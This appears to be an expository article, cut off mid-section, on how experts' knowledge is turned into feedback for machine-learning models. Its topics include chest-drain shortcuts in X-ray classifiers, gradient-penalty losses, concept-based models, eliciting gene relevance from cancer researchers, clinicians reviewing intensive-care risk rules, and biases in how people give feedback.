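# Translating model features into domain concepts so that experts can give feedback

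## Features, concepts and expert feedback

Machine-learning models learn from examples to predict an outcome, and experts in the relevant field often have firm views on what the prediction should be based on. A radiologist knows which marks on an X-ray are evidence of a disease, and a lawyer knows which facts about a defendant tend to matter. Researchers in interactive and explainable machine learning try to collect this knowledge as feedback and use it to correct models. A recurring difficulty is that a model computes with pixels, medical codes or thousands of unnamed internal numbers, while the expert thinks in terms like "anxiety" or "bone spur". Somebody has to translate the model's numbers into the expert's terms before the expert can comment on them, and then translate the comment into a change in the model.

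### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. If many of the pneumothorax images in a training set come from patients who already have a drain, a classifier can score well by detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

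*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with this fault, trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the model's errors, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and labelled the test set for drains. Of the test pneumothoraces, 80% had one. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which are the untreated and dangerous cases.

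A drain is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for the disease. Newer models still rely on it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where the drain pointed to the right answer, but 0.23, much worse than guessing, where it pointed to the wrong one. They found the same dependence in a classifier built on a large pretrained medical image model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a smaller gap in a model pretrained on images and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, although some of the drain labels they used were wrong.

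A radiologist could state the needed correction in one sentence, that the chest drain should not count. Explaining how to act on that correction requires some terms. A *feature* is one number that a model takes in or computes, such as the brightness of a pixel, the count of a medical code or an activation inside a network. A *domain concept* is a property that practitioners of a field name and reason with, such as the presence of a chest drain. An *attribution* is a score for how much a feature or concept contributed to a model's output. Attributions are familiar from heatmaps, which colour each pixel or region of an image by its score.

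*Importance feedback* is an expert's statement about how much, if at all, something should count in a prediction. *Talking Back* (2025) lists several forms, including hard constraints (the model must use age) and rankings of features by importance. Feedback is feature-level if it is about single features and concept-level if it is about concepts built from many features. "The drain should not count" is concept-level, which causes most of the difficulty.

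### A penalty for the wrong reasons

The best-known method for using importance feedback works at the level of features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let yₙₖ be 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let ŷₙₖ be the probability that the model gives to that class. The expert's feedback goes into a table A, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. An entry Aₙⱼ = 1 means that feature j should be irrelevant for example n. An entry of 0 means that the expert has raised no objection. The loss is then:

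L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The sum before λ₁ is ordinary cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct class. Ross and colleagues label it "right answers".

The part after λ₁ is the new "right reasons" term. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how fast the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes changes when feature j changes slightly. Multiplying by Aₙⱼ sets the gradient to zero wherever the expert has marked nothing. Squaring penalizes both positive and negative gradients, and penalizes large ones much more. The model can lower this term only by becoming less sensitive to the marked features.

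The last part is a standard penalty on large parameters θᵢ and has nothing to do with the expert.

Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features but don't reward relevant ones, because the gradient on a relevant feature can rightly be small when the model is far from a decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. The penalty is soft because human marks may be imprecise. Its strength, λ₁, is hard to tune on held-out data, the usual method, if those data contain the same spurious cue, since a model that exploits the cue will look best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size. Far beyond that point, the model stops fitting the labels and does no better than chance.

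The experimenters tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in testing it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked in A, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on digits with no squares. On a simpler set of coloured images, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to move the model from one rule to another. In both cases the experimenters had added the cue themselves and knew exactly which pixels to mark.

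Much depends on the marks, because without them a penalty can't distinguish shortcuts from real causes. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed other penalties when shortcuts are mixed up with real causes that nobody has identified. An L1 penalty, which favours using few inputs, can keep the shortcut and drop the real cause when the two always occur together. An L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights, weakens both.

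Researchers still use the 2017 loss. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) applied it to photographs of people, using ready-made outlines of each person in place of a user's marks. The share of background pixels with high attribution fell from 0.31 to between 0.19 and 0.23, but accuracy also fell, from 74.6% to between 68% and 72%.

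### Where marking single features breaks down

The method is most natural when each feature has a name. Ross and colleagues retell a well-known case of a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of *lower* risk, because asthmatic patients had received better care. Since asthma was a single attribute in those records, a doctor who saw it in a list of attributions could object at once, and a practitioner could mark its column of A for every patient. Even then, the loss could only stop the model from using asthma, not make it treat asthma as raising the risk.

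No expert, however, can judge whether the pixel in row 80, column 112 should count, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and a drain in the next. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when features are not individually meaningful, the gradients are hard to interpret and A is hard to specify. Heatmaps help only partly. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar et al., 2025) reviews studies in which users struggled to tell which objects the highlighted regions contained, and wanted to know why a region mattered as well as where it was.

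Sometimes knowing where a network looks doesn't help. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on digits that each had their own colour. It scored 100% in training but 23% on test digits with the colours changed. The heatmap for a misread zero lay on the zero, as it should, but the network was using the colour of the strokes instead of their shape. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask over those pixels would rule out both. A person would want to give the feedback "never focus on the color", which a map of locations cannot express.

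Features can confuse experts even when they are described in words. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe working with social workers who use a risk score to screen reports of child abuse. The model was a simple linear one with over 400 features, all hand-made and described in words. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Which features are readable also depends on the reader. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zewe (2022) reports that hospital clinicians who worked with the same group wanted actual heart-rate values instead of computed trends, while specialists in online education wanted forum posts and similar counts merged into "participation".

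A list of pixels sorted by attribution can hide the effect of an object that covers many pixels. Suppose a classifier adds up a contribution from each pixel to get the log-odds of pneumothorax, and a drain covers 400 pixels that each add 0.01. One of these pixels moves an even chance from 50% to about 50.2%, so an expert reading down the list would pass over it, if the list included it at all. Together the 400 pixels add 4, which moves an even chance to about 98%.

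Adding up attributions by concept would reveal the problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives a real example in which "fur" contributed more than "eye" to the classification of a dog, although the ordinary heatmap did not clearly show this. But adding up the drain pixels requires knowing which pixels belong to the drain.

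The penalty itself is also too weak when a cue is spread over many pixels. Suppose the expert does mark all 400 pixels, and the penalty acts directly on the score. Before multiplication by λ₁, the penalty is 400 × 0.01² = 0.04. If a single pixel had the same total effect, the penalty would be 4² = 16, which is 400 times as large. It would also be 16 if it applied to the drain as a unit, meaning to the change in score when all the drain's pixels change together. Ross and colleagues penalise log-probabilities instead of a raw score, but the arithmetic has the same form.

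Marking pixels is also slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, has 50,176 pixels, so the table A would have about 5.6 billion entries for a collection the size of CXR14. In practice, an annotator would draw an outline and leave many images unmarked, which the loss allows. But a drain lies in a different place in every film, so each outline works for only one image. Kina and Petersen list the need for boxes or outlines as a drawback of an earlier remedy for the drain problem.

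### Two translations

The radiologist needs a function that takes in the pixels and outputs whether a drain is present. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses a function g to map the features x to concepts c, so that c = g(x), and a second function f to map the concepts to a prediction, ŷ = f(c). The whole model is f(g(x)). The paper works with medical records, where the raw features are codes for particular drugs and diagnoses, while the clinician thinks in concepts such as "this patient has anxiety".

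For the X-ray, let c₁ be 1 if a drain is present, let c₂ be 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible, and let the invented score be 4c₁ + 2c₂ − 3. A patient with an untreated collapse scores −1. A patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain scores +1, so the model ranks the two patients in the wrong order. The expert has two numbers to review instead of 50,176, and can see that the drain's weight of 4 is a mistake. Setting that weight to zero changes the scores to −1 and −3, which corrects the order.

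This works only as well as g does. If the detector for "lung edge" has learned to respond to drains, the drain still has an influence through that concept after c₁ is deleted. Lage and Doshi-Velez raise this objection to black-box concept definitions, which is why they want a g that the expert can read. Plain labelling errors also matter. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images from CXR14 and found that three automatically labelled "no drain" did contain one.

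Often a concept has no existing definition in terms of the raw data. *Talking Back* gives the example of "unusual behaviour", which people use in making a decision. In such cases, somebody has to build g from rules, labelled examples or the expert's answers.

The function g translates features into concepts that the expert can read. As Stammer and colleagues point out, the expert's answer then has to be translated back into the terms in which the model represents its input. This is trivial in the toy score above, where the drain has its own weight, but an ordinary image network has no such weight. A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem by predicting concepts first and then using only those for the final prediction. Another option is to keep the ordinary network and penalise its reliance on concept directions among its internal activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their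 Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this, using a sparse autoencoder to find some of the directions.

A method can succeed at one translation and fail at the other. With a perfect drain detector, a radiologist can see what is wrong with the classifier, but the problem remains until the classifier is changed. A penalty needs either a drain detector or outlines to identify what to penalize.

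### From an answer to an update

In most projects a practitioner, the person who builds and maintains the model, translates expert feedback back into changes to the model. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways to do this into six combinations along two axes. The first is the level of the feedback, which can be *domain-level* (a general statement about the task) or *observation-level* (about particular cases). The second is what the practitioner changes. Training looks for the parameters θ, within some allowed set Θ, that minimize the total loss over a dataset D, so the practitioner can change the data D, the loss, or the set Θ.

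| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | Generate or alter examples so that they follow the expert's rule | Add a term that penalises breaking the rule | Choose among candidate models, or edit weights directly |
| **Observation-level feedback** | Add, relabel or reweight examples | Attach extra information to cases, such as attributions or concept labels, and train on it | Add or remove input features |

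One piece of feedback can lead to any of the three changes. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The practitioner could add and remove examples until the data follow that pattern, penalise the model whenever it breaks the pattern, or search only among models that cannot break it.

The loss of Ross and colleagues can incorporate both observation-level and domain-level feedback. An expert who marks regions on individual images gives observation-level feedback, which changes the loss. An expert who rules out a column for every patient, as with asthma, gives domain-level feedback, which the same formula can incorporate. "Ignore drains" is also domain-level feedback, but when the features are pixels there is no column to rule out, so the practitioner must either collect marks image by image or have a g that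 finds the drains.

A coding agent can now do some of the practitioner's work. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians stated their requirements in plain language to an agent that wrote and tuned the training code. For a pneumothorax classifier that was meant not to rely on drains in the image, the partial correlation used to measure that reliance fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. The concept was easy to name, and the clinicians already knew it was a problem.

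Some feedback is less definite. Chen and colleagues consider three comments a lawyer might make about a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The vaguest is "I have a general sense of what the model should not do", which the practitioner has to follow up with more questions. A complaint that the dataset has too few people from a minority group leads fairly directly to collecting more data or reweighting the existing data. The third comment, "This factor usually has limited importance for predicting recidivism", is importance feedback, which the practitioner treats as domain-level feedback. The practitioner can either generate data in which the factor does not correlate with the outcome and retrain the model, or penalise the model's gradient with respect to the factor, much as Ross and colleagues do.

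Both options lose part of what the lawyer said. "Limited" is more than zero and "usually" allows for exceptions, but both options push the factor's influence towards zero in every case. A gentler penalty would leave some influence, but the lawyer gave no number for setting it. Both options also assume that the factor is one column in the data. If the lawyer meant something like unstable housing, it might be spread over changes of address, shelter stays and missed letters. The practitioner would first have to work out which columns make it up, probably by asking the lawyer.

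## Cancer genomics and intensive care: asking about a few features or about rules

When experts already recognise a model's features by name, a practitioner may not need to build concepts. For example, a cancer biologist may well know whether a mutation in a particular gene makes tumour cells more sensitive to a particular drug. But there are thousands of genes, and no expert has time to discuss them all.

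Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2018), in *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge*, tried to predict how strongly cells from patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to each of 12 drugs. The data had 44 patient samples with 2,942 genomic features each, according to Martinelli (2023) in *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for health*. With so many more features than patients, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and most of them predict badly for the next patient. More patients would help, but they are expensive to find and measure. Sundin and colleagues kept the features as they were and used an algorithm to pick the few worth asking an expert about. If a few questions are enough, nobody has to define a concept or build a map g.

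### Choosing which gene to ask about

Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski (2016) used an earlier and cruder version of the idea in *Regression with n → 1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. They predicted a patient's response to a drug by multiplying each gene's value by a weight and adding up the products. They first estimated the weights from a handful of earlier patients, then assumed that an expert could state any gene's true weight but would answer only a few requests. Their algorithm requests the weight of the gene with the largest product of value and estimated weight, replaces the estimate with the expert's number, and moves on to the next largest.

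Suppose gene A has a value of 2 and an estimated weight of 0.5, so it adds 1.0 to the prediction. Gene B has a value of 3 and an estimated weight of 0.1, so it adds 0.3. The algorithm selects A for the first question to the expert, because an error in A's weight probably affects the prediction more. If the expert answers that the weight should be 0.2, A's contribution drops to 0.4.

Soare and colleagues proved that this order reduces the expected squared error fastest if two conditions hold. The largest product must also have the largest expected error, and that error must correlate with the errors in the other products at least as strongly as any other product's error does. The first condition can easily fail. The starting weights come from a method that sets most of them to exactly zero, so a gene that matters, but whose effect did not show up in the first few patients, has a product of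 zero and is asked about last. Still, in simulations with 150 features, of which only five had any effect, the algorithm did better than asking about features at random or asking about those with the highest values.

Doctors cannot state the weight of a gene to one decimal place, so later methods use easier questions. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) treated questioning an expert as probabilistic inference, in which each answer is another piece of data for the model. Sundin and colleagues extended this method. In their version, the expert says whether a gene is relevant to the response to a drug and, if the expert knows, whether it raises or lowers that response.

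The model is still a weighted sum, but it starts from the assumption that many genes have no effect. For one drug, the weight w of a gene is:

w = 0, with probability 1 − ρ

w drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², with probability ρ

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the point at zero for the weights of irrelevant genes, and the slab is the wide bell curve for the weights of relevant ones. The model learns ρ, the share of genes that are relevant, together with the weights.

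Once the model has seen the patient data, it has a probability p that a given gene is relevant. Let π be the probability that the expert answers correctly. By Bayes' rule, the answer "relevant" changes p to:

pπ / (pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π))

Sundin and colleagues assumed at the outset that their experts would be right 19 times out of 20, so π is about 0.95. For a gene with p = 0.05, the answer "relevant" raises the probability to 0.5, while "not relevant" lowers it to about 0.003. The second answer changes little because the gene's probability of being relevant was already low.

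An expert's answer that a feature is relevant allows its weight to differ from zero, but the bell curve is symmetrical, so whether the weight is positive or negative must still be learned from the patient data. 44 patients are often too few for that. An answer about direction shifts the weight to one side of zero, which changes the prediction.

To choose the next question, the algorithm goes through every pair of a gene and a drug that it has not yet asked about, and works out how much each possible answer would change the predictions. The score of a pair is:

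Σₐ P(a) · Σₙ KL(prediction for patient n after answer a ‖ prediction for patient n now)

Here P(a) is the model's probability for answer a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When two normal distributions have the same spread and their means are k standard deviations apart, the divergence is k²/2. For example, one gene might have a 5% chance of the answer "relevant", which would move one patient's prediction by a full standard deviation. If any other answer would change nothing, the gene's score is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Under the same assumption, a second gene with a 50% chance of "relevant", which would move the prediction by half a standard deviation, has a score of 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, so the algorithm selects the second gene for feedback. Refitting the whole model for every possible answer would take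 too long, so the researchers use a rough update instead.

The score measures how much an answer would change the predictions, not how much it would improve them. If the expert is wrong more often than the model assumes, the algorithm will select the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

Sundin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which only counts the change in the prediction for the patient who needs treatment now.

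### Two experts on multiple myeloma

The two experts in the myeloma study were a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate. The questions covered only 162 genes whose mutations are known to contribute to cancer. Both experts answered all the questions in advance, and the researchers then replayed the answers in different orders to see how quickly the predictions improved.

According to the results Martinelli reproduces, the mean squared error was 1.050 without any expert, 1.040 with all of the doctoral candidate's answers and 1.025 with all of the senior researcher's. Predicting the average response for everyone gives an error of 1.079, so the model explained about 2.7% of the variation between patients on its own and about 5% with the senior researcher's help. The C-index, the probability of putting two patients in the right order, rose from 0.577 to 0.597. Guessing would give 0.5. These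 are small gains on a hard problem, on which elastic net, a standard method for data of this kind, did worse than predicting the average.

Nearly all of the senior researcher's contribution came from answers that gave the direction of an effect. When the model used those answers only as statements of relevance, the error was 1.048, hardly better than with no expert. Discarding the "not relevant" answers made no noticeable difference, as expected from the arithmetic of the prior.

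The main result, shown in the table, is the number of questions each order needed to reach 80% of the final improvement.

| Order of questions | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,362 | 1,619 |
| Chosen to help all patients | 1,871 | 35 |
| Chosen to help one patient (targeted) | 230 | 81 |

The targeted version needed 17% as many questions as random order for one expert and 5% for the other, which averages to the 11% in Sundin and colleagues' abstract. That figure needs some care, partly because the doctoral candidate's answers reduced the error by only 0.010 in total, and 80% of that is tiny. The targeted version also picks its questions for one patient, and although the answers carry over to the next patient, that patient may need more questions. The version that tried to help all patients did worse than random order with the senior researcher, and its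 very quick success with the doctoral candidate was not stable.

Martinelli also asks why the error did not always fall as the experts gave more answers, and points to the assumption that they were right 19 times out of 20. If they were right less often, the model gives too much weight to some wrong answers.

In a second test, on a larger dataset, the researchers simulated the expert. The task was to predict the levels of four blood fats, including two types of cholesterol, from 3,107 genetic variants. The model trained on 1,000 people, and the answers came from a separate analysis of 24,925 people. With all the answers, the share of variation that the model explained rose from 1.8% to 3.2%. Only 109 of the 12,428 possible questions had the answer "relevant", so 1,000 random questions would turn up about nine of them. Asking in random order turned up almost nothing useful in the first 1,000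 questions, while the chosen orders improved the predictions much sooner. This test shows that the selection works when the answers are good, but not whether a person would give such answers.

The two myeloma experts' answers improved predictions for different drugs. *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (Sundin, Peltola and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study with a slightly different dataset of 51 patients, reports the error for each drug. The senior researcher's answers reduced the error for all three drugs that block the proteins MEK1 and MEK2. For one of them, pimasertib, the error fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The doctoral candidate's answers increased the error for these three drugs, to 0.83 for pimasertib. For the two steroid drugs, the candidate's answers reduced the error, and the senior researcher's made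 almost no difference.

A practitioner with both sets of answers would want to use each expert where that expert is reliable. The model could in principle learn a separate π for each expert and each drug, but with so few patients it would have little evidence for doing so. Chen and colleagues list combining contradictory feedback from several experts as an open problem. They add that any way of settling the contradictions involves value judgements that practitioners should make explicit.

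### When the expert doesn't know

The 2017 version also reports the experts' answers. The form covered 161 mutations and 7 larger chromosome changes for each of the 12 drugs, or 2,016 feature-drug pairs. The experts answered from memory.

| Answer | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, raises the response | 192 | 47 |
| Relevant, lowers the response | 14 | 34 |
| Relevant, direction unknown | 26 | 372 |
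| Not relevant | 13 | 0 |
| I don't know | 1,771 | 1,563 |

The senior researcher answered "I don't know" to 88% of the questions and the doctoral candidate to 78%. These were the easy questions, since the form left out 2,864 mutations with no known link to cancer. The remaining answers contain even fewer separate judgements, because the experts gave the same answer for all drugs with the same target. They had also seen the patient data before the study. The researchers told them to answer from general knowledge, but some of the answers may reflect those patients.

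Soare and colleagues had simulated an expert who could judge only some of the features, between 90% and 50% of them, chosen at random. The algorithm skipped any feature the expert didn't know. Even at 50%, it beat the simpler strategies, which could ask about every feature. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm could tell in advance what the expert knew, so a skipped feature used none of the budget. In practice the expert has to read each question before answering "I don't know". Unlike the simulated expert, the myeloma experts could judge far fewer than half of the features, and those were not a random selection.

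Soare and colleagues tested the effect of noisy answers by adding random errors to the expert's numbers. Once the variance of the errors exceeded 0.3, with true values between 0 and 1, asking about random features gave worse predictions than asking nothing. Asking about the features with the highest values did even more harm, which grew with each extra answer, because a high value multiplies the error in the weight. Choosing features by the largest product still beat asking nothing, but its advantage shrank as the noise grew.

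The score based on KL divergence doesn't account for the chance that the expert won't know the answer. Sundin and colleagues therefore also tried choosing questions with a bandit algorithm that predicts whether the expert will have an answer. Bandit algorithms balance options that have worked before against options whose results are still uncertain. This one describes each gene-drug pair by whether the gene is a target of the drug, whether it belongs to the same biological pathway as a target, and which of 130 known pathways it is part of. If the expert has just answered a question about one gene in a pathway, the algorithm becomes more likely to choose questions about other genes in that pathway.

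With this pathway information, the bandit algorithm identified 42% of the pairs that the senior researcher could judge and 46% of those the doctoral candidate could, compared with 27% and 23% when it used only patient data. To reach half of the possible improvement with the senior researcher, the bandit needed 191 questions, the KL score 496 and random order 1,139. With the doctoral candidate, the KL score needed only 43 questions and the bandit 562, and the bandit's advantage over random order could have been chance. An obvious next step would be to multiply the KL score by the bandit's score, to select questions that are both useful and answerable.

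All the myeloma results come from replayed answers. Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions in Small Data Sets*, had people answer live. The task was to predict how often other researchers in artificial intelligence would cite a paper, using 457 keywords and only 81 training papers. The experts were 23 doctoral students and postdocs with at least two years of research experience in machine learning. In each of 20 rounds, they saw ten keywords and marked the ones they expected to go with more citations. The model then treated the weight of a marked keyword as positive and probably larger than most.

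The answers of all 23 participants improved the predictions. On average, the error fell from 0.93 to 0.84, and the share of variation that the model explained rose from 7% to 16%. A bandit algorithm chose the keywords for 11 participants, and the other 12 got them in random order. Predictions improved faster in the early rounds when the algorithm chose, and the largest gap between the two average curves was statistically significant (p = 0.026). The session took about half an hour. These gains are larger than those for myeloma, probably in part because the participants could have an opinion on nearly every keyword.

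Asking about a few features is therefore a serious alternative to building concepts when experts know the features by name and can say in which direction they act. A similar question-by-question procedure can also collect accept-or-reject answers about which medical codes belong to a concept. Asking about features does not help with pixels or a network's internal activations. It also treats each feature separately, and a doctor in intensive care may not be able to say much about a heart rate of 110 without knowing the patient's age, temperature and blood pressure.

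### Rules about intensive-care patients

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-augmented machine learning*, asked doctors about combinations of features. They used a large collection of intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. Their starting point was a method that turns data into rules. It first fits many small decision trees, each of which splits the patients by a few yes-or-no questions. Every path through a tree is a rule, such as "older than 75, with systolic blood pressure below 100" (an invented example). The model then adds up the rules that apply to a patient:

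score = a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(x)

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if the patient with features x meets all the conditions of rule k, and 0 otherwise. A penalty on the size of the weights aₖ sets most of them to zero, leaving only the useful rules, of which this study had 126.

A rule works like a rough, machine-made g. It combines several features into one statement that is true or false of a patient. The statement may not match any concept that doctors have a word for, but a clinician can at least picture the patients it describes.

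Fifteen clinicians judged the rules through an online platform. For each rule, they estimated whether the patients it described had a higher or lower risk of death than the whole group. They didn't see the weights or have to say how important anything was. The researchers could then compare the clinicians' estimates with the death rates in the records, for example by ranking the rules by risk, once from the estimates and once from the data, and looking at the rules whose ranks differ most.

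The clinicians and the data agreed on most of the rules. A large disagreement could mean that the clinicians were wrong or that there was a problem with the records. When Gennatas and colleagues examined the rules with the largest disagreements, they found one miscoded variable and one hidden confounder, a factor missing from the model that distorted the apparent risk. Similarly, the missing factor for the asthma patients with pneumonia was the better care they received. A doctor can notice such a problem from a rule without knowing how the model works.

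The team then removed rules according to the amount of disagreement. The filtered model predicted better on data from outside the training sample and needed fewer patients to train. It may have predicted better because rules that depend on how one hospital recorded a measurement fail when the recording changes, whereas rules that reflect how patients become ill should keep working. It may have needed fewer patients because the death rate in a small subgroup is unreliable when there are few patients, and the clinicians' estimates help to remove rules that arose by chance.

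The filter can remove correct rules that doctors didn't know about, because the clinicians sometimes over- or underestimated the true risk. A practitioner could instead keep such rules but penalize them more heavily, by replacing the usual penalty λΣₖ|aₖ| with λΣₖsₖ|aₖ|, where sₖ grows with the disagreement about rule k. A rule with strong support in the data would then stay in the model. Investigating the rule first is better still, because that is the only way to distinguish a coding error from a discovery.

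In the myeloma study, Sundin and colleagues asked experts for information that the data lacked. Gennatas and colleagues instead asked clinicians about something they could already estimate from the data, and used the answers to check the records. This let them see where the clinicians' judgments differed from the data, but it requires enough patients to estimate each group's risk.

### How well experts know what they rely on

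In many proposals for importance feedback, experts give more than a yes or no. *Talking Back* suggests letting a doctor set importance values with sliders, for example 0.8 for a raised white blood cell count, 0.4 for fever and 0.2 for the patient's history. Whether these values are meaningful depends partly on whether people know how much weight they give each piece of evidence.

Psychologists have studied this for decades by comparing two sets of weights. For example, a doctor judges a long series of patients described by the same few cues. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the judgements from the cues, and its coefficients show how much each cue moved the judgements. The doctor also states how much weight each cue received, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (Slovic and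 Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed such studies and found serious mismatches. People overestimated their reliance on minor cues and underestimated their reliance on a few major ones. A doctor might divide the points 40, 30, 20 and 10 when the regression gives 70, 20, 8 and 2 (invented numbers).

Later research is more favourable to the experts. Reilly and Doherty (1989), in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, showed people several sets of weights, including their own as inferred from their judgements. Many could recognise their own set, even though their stated weights had not matched it well. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, reviewed the field and argued that the evidence for poor self-insight is weaker than its reputation suggests, partly because of how studies had measured self-insight. The inferred weights are also an imperfect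 standard. If two cues nearly always occur together, a regression can't show which one the doctor used, and it may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

The reasons people give also change from case to case. *Talking Back* gives the example of a selection panel that prefers one job candidate for a PhD and many publications, and another for industrial experience and large grants. Both explanations can be honest, but neither provides weights that would apply to every candidate.

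If the older finding holds even in part, practitioners should trust the small weights on a slider less than the large ones, because an expert who sets a minor factor to 0.2 may hardly use it. It may be safer to ask experts which factors matter most and in which direction they act, or to show them several sets of weights and ask which looks right.

The evidence on self-insight also applies less when experts are asked about their field than when they are asked about their own judgment. A doctor who is wrong about how he or she makes decisions can still be right about medicine. The myeloma experts were asked about genes and drugs, and the intensive-care clinicians about the risk of a group of patients, so neither had to describe their own thinking. The lawyer who says that a factor "usually has limited importance" might mean either that it has little effect on reoffending or that lawyers give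 it little weight. A practitioner can test the first claim against data, but the second is the sort of statement that Slovic and Lichtenstein found to be unreliable.

### The order of the examples

When a system shows its explanations one by one and asks the user to correct them, their order may affect the feedback of even an expert with good judgement. Earlier research suggested that people who first saw a model do well came to rely on it too much, while those who first saw it fail trusted it too little. However, the participants in that research chose which items to look at and could not correct the model.

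Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that were closer to real correction, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could choose when it made mistakes. Half the photographs were easy and half were hard.

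In the first experiment, 359 people each judged the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Accuracy, measured as the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered, was 0.76 in the rising and falling groups and 0.75 in the constant group.

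Order most clearly affected how far people followed the model's wrong boxes in hard photographs. Their final box overlapped with the model's wrong box by 0.19 in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 0.24 in both other groups. Pesenti and colleagues describe this as a small effect, in which early failures make people rely less on the model when they are unsure. The gap is only 0.05, but that is about half the standard deviation between participants, so it isn't negligible for hard photographs. Participants did not seem to notice the effect. The three groups' average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

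The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether the effect carries over from one session to the next. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model was supposedly updated with everyone's feedback. In the second session, all three groups judged the same 40 new photographs, with 60% of the boxes correct. Average accuracy was 0.78 in every group. Overlap with the model's boxes was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the differences were not statistically significant. The groups differed significantly only in how much accuracy dropped when the box was wrong, by one to three percentage points.

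Shuffling the examples is the simplest remedy for an effect within a session. But it may conflict with methods that reduce the effort of giving feedback, because an algorithm that picks the most informative question next also sets the order. An algorithm that starts with the model's most doubtful cases would probably show the expert many errors early. In the first experiment, seeing many errors early made people slightly more sceptical of wrong boxes.

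It is less clear how far the results apply to importance feedback from experts. The participants were members of the public, and each photograph had a right answer that anyone could see with enough time. A biologist deciding whether a gene matters has no such answer. The only effect of order on reliance also appeared in the hard photographs, where people were least sure.

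## Psychiatric records: building concepts from medical codes

In hospital records, anxiety can appear under many codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. One anxious patient's record may contain a code for generalised anxiety, while another's may have only a prescription for the sedative lorazepam.

Lage and Doshi-Velez developed a way to find the codes that belong to a concept by asking the expert a series of short questions. Their main test used the records of 9,802 patients with depression to predict whether a patient would be given an atypical antipsychotic, such as quetiapine or olanzapine, within a year of a first antidepressant. Each of the 989 features was the number of times one code appeared in the two years before that antidepressant. Half of the patients received an antipsychotic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

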